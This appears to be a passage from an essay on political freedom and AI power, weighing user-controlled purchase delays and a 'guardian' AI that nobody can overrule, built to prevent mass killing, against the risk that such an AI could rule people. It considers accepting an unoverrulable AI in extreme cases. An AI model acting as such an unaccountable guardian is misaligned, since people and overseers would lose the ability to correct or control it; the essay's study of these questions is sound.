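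A delay she chose in advance, perhaps 24 hours, would protect her better. She should be able to shorten it for future purchases, but only after the current delay has run out. Neither the bank nor the AI's developer should be able to lengthen it. When it ends, the lock should open even if the AI is convinced she is about to lose her savings. Otherwise the AI would be deciding how she may spend her money. A court might sometimes have good reason to protect someone who can no longer manage her own affairs, but that power should belong to the court, with a right of appeal, and not to the AI.

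### The guardian

An AI that leaves everyone alone except to prevent mass killing is the strongest case for a powerful AI that nobody can overrule, and Luck's second future relies on something similar. Non-interference supports such an AI if it reliably stops killers and does nothing else, because being killed takes away all of a person's options.

Republicans would object, as they would to Luck's AI, that anything strong enough to stop an army could do much more to people than stop their armies.

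Supporters might say that such an AI would know best. Robert Dahl, the political theorist who wrote *On Democracy*, argued that no group of human guardians could have the knowledge and virtue needed to rule others. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* raises the possibility that a superintelligence could have the necessary knowledge, which would remove part of Dahl's objection. But it also cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer from someone's expertise that they should be the boss.

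Designers could reduce the problem by giving the guardian narrower powers. For example, it might only check orders at the machines that make DNA and block any for known pathogens. The worst it could do then is stop all production, which would hurt hospitals and researchers but wouldn't let it rule anyone. Independent laboratories could review its refusals, and several would have to agree before a machine made something the guardian had blocked.

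But a guardian that controlled only those machines couldn't stop people from killing in other ways. Killers used machetes in much of the 1994 Rwandan genocide. To prevent that, an AI would need the ability to watch and overpower crowds almost anywhere, and it could use the same ability to break up a peaceful protest. The more kinds of mass killing a guardian can prevent, the harder it is to keep it from being able to rule.

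Where a narrow guardian would be enough, designers have good reason to build one, because it would protect people while leaving them far less dependent on its goodwill than a general one would. If only a general guardian could prevent a likely catastrophe, the two standards would diverge. Non-interference would favour building it if the designers were confident enough in its motives. Republicans would have to choose between living under a master and risking the catastrophe. They could reasonably choose the master if the alternative was extinction, but they would still have reason to keep looking for a way to take back its power.
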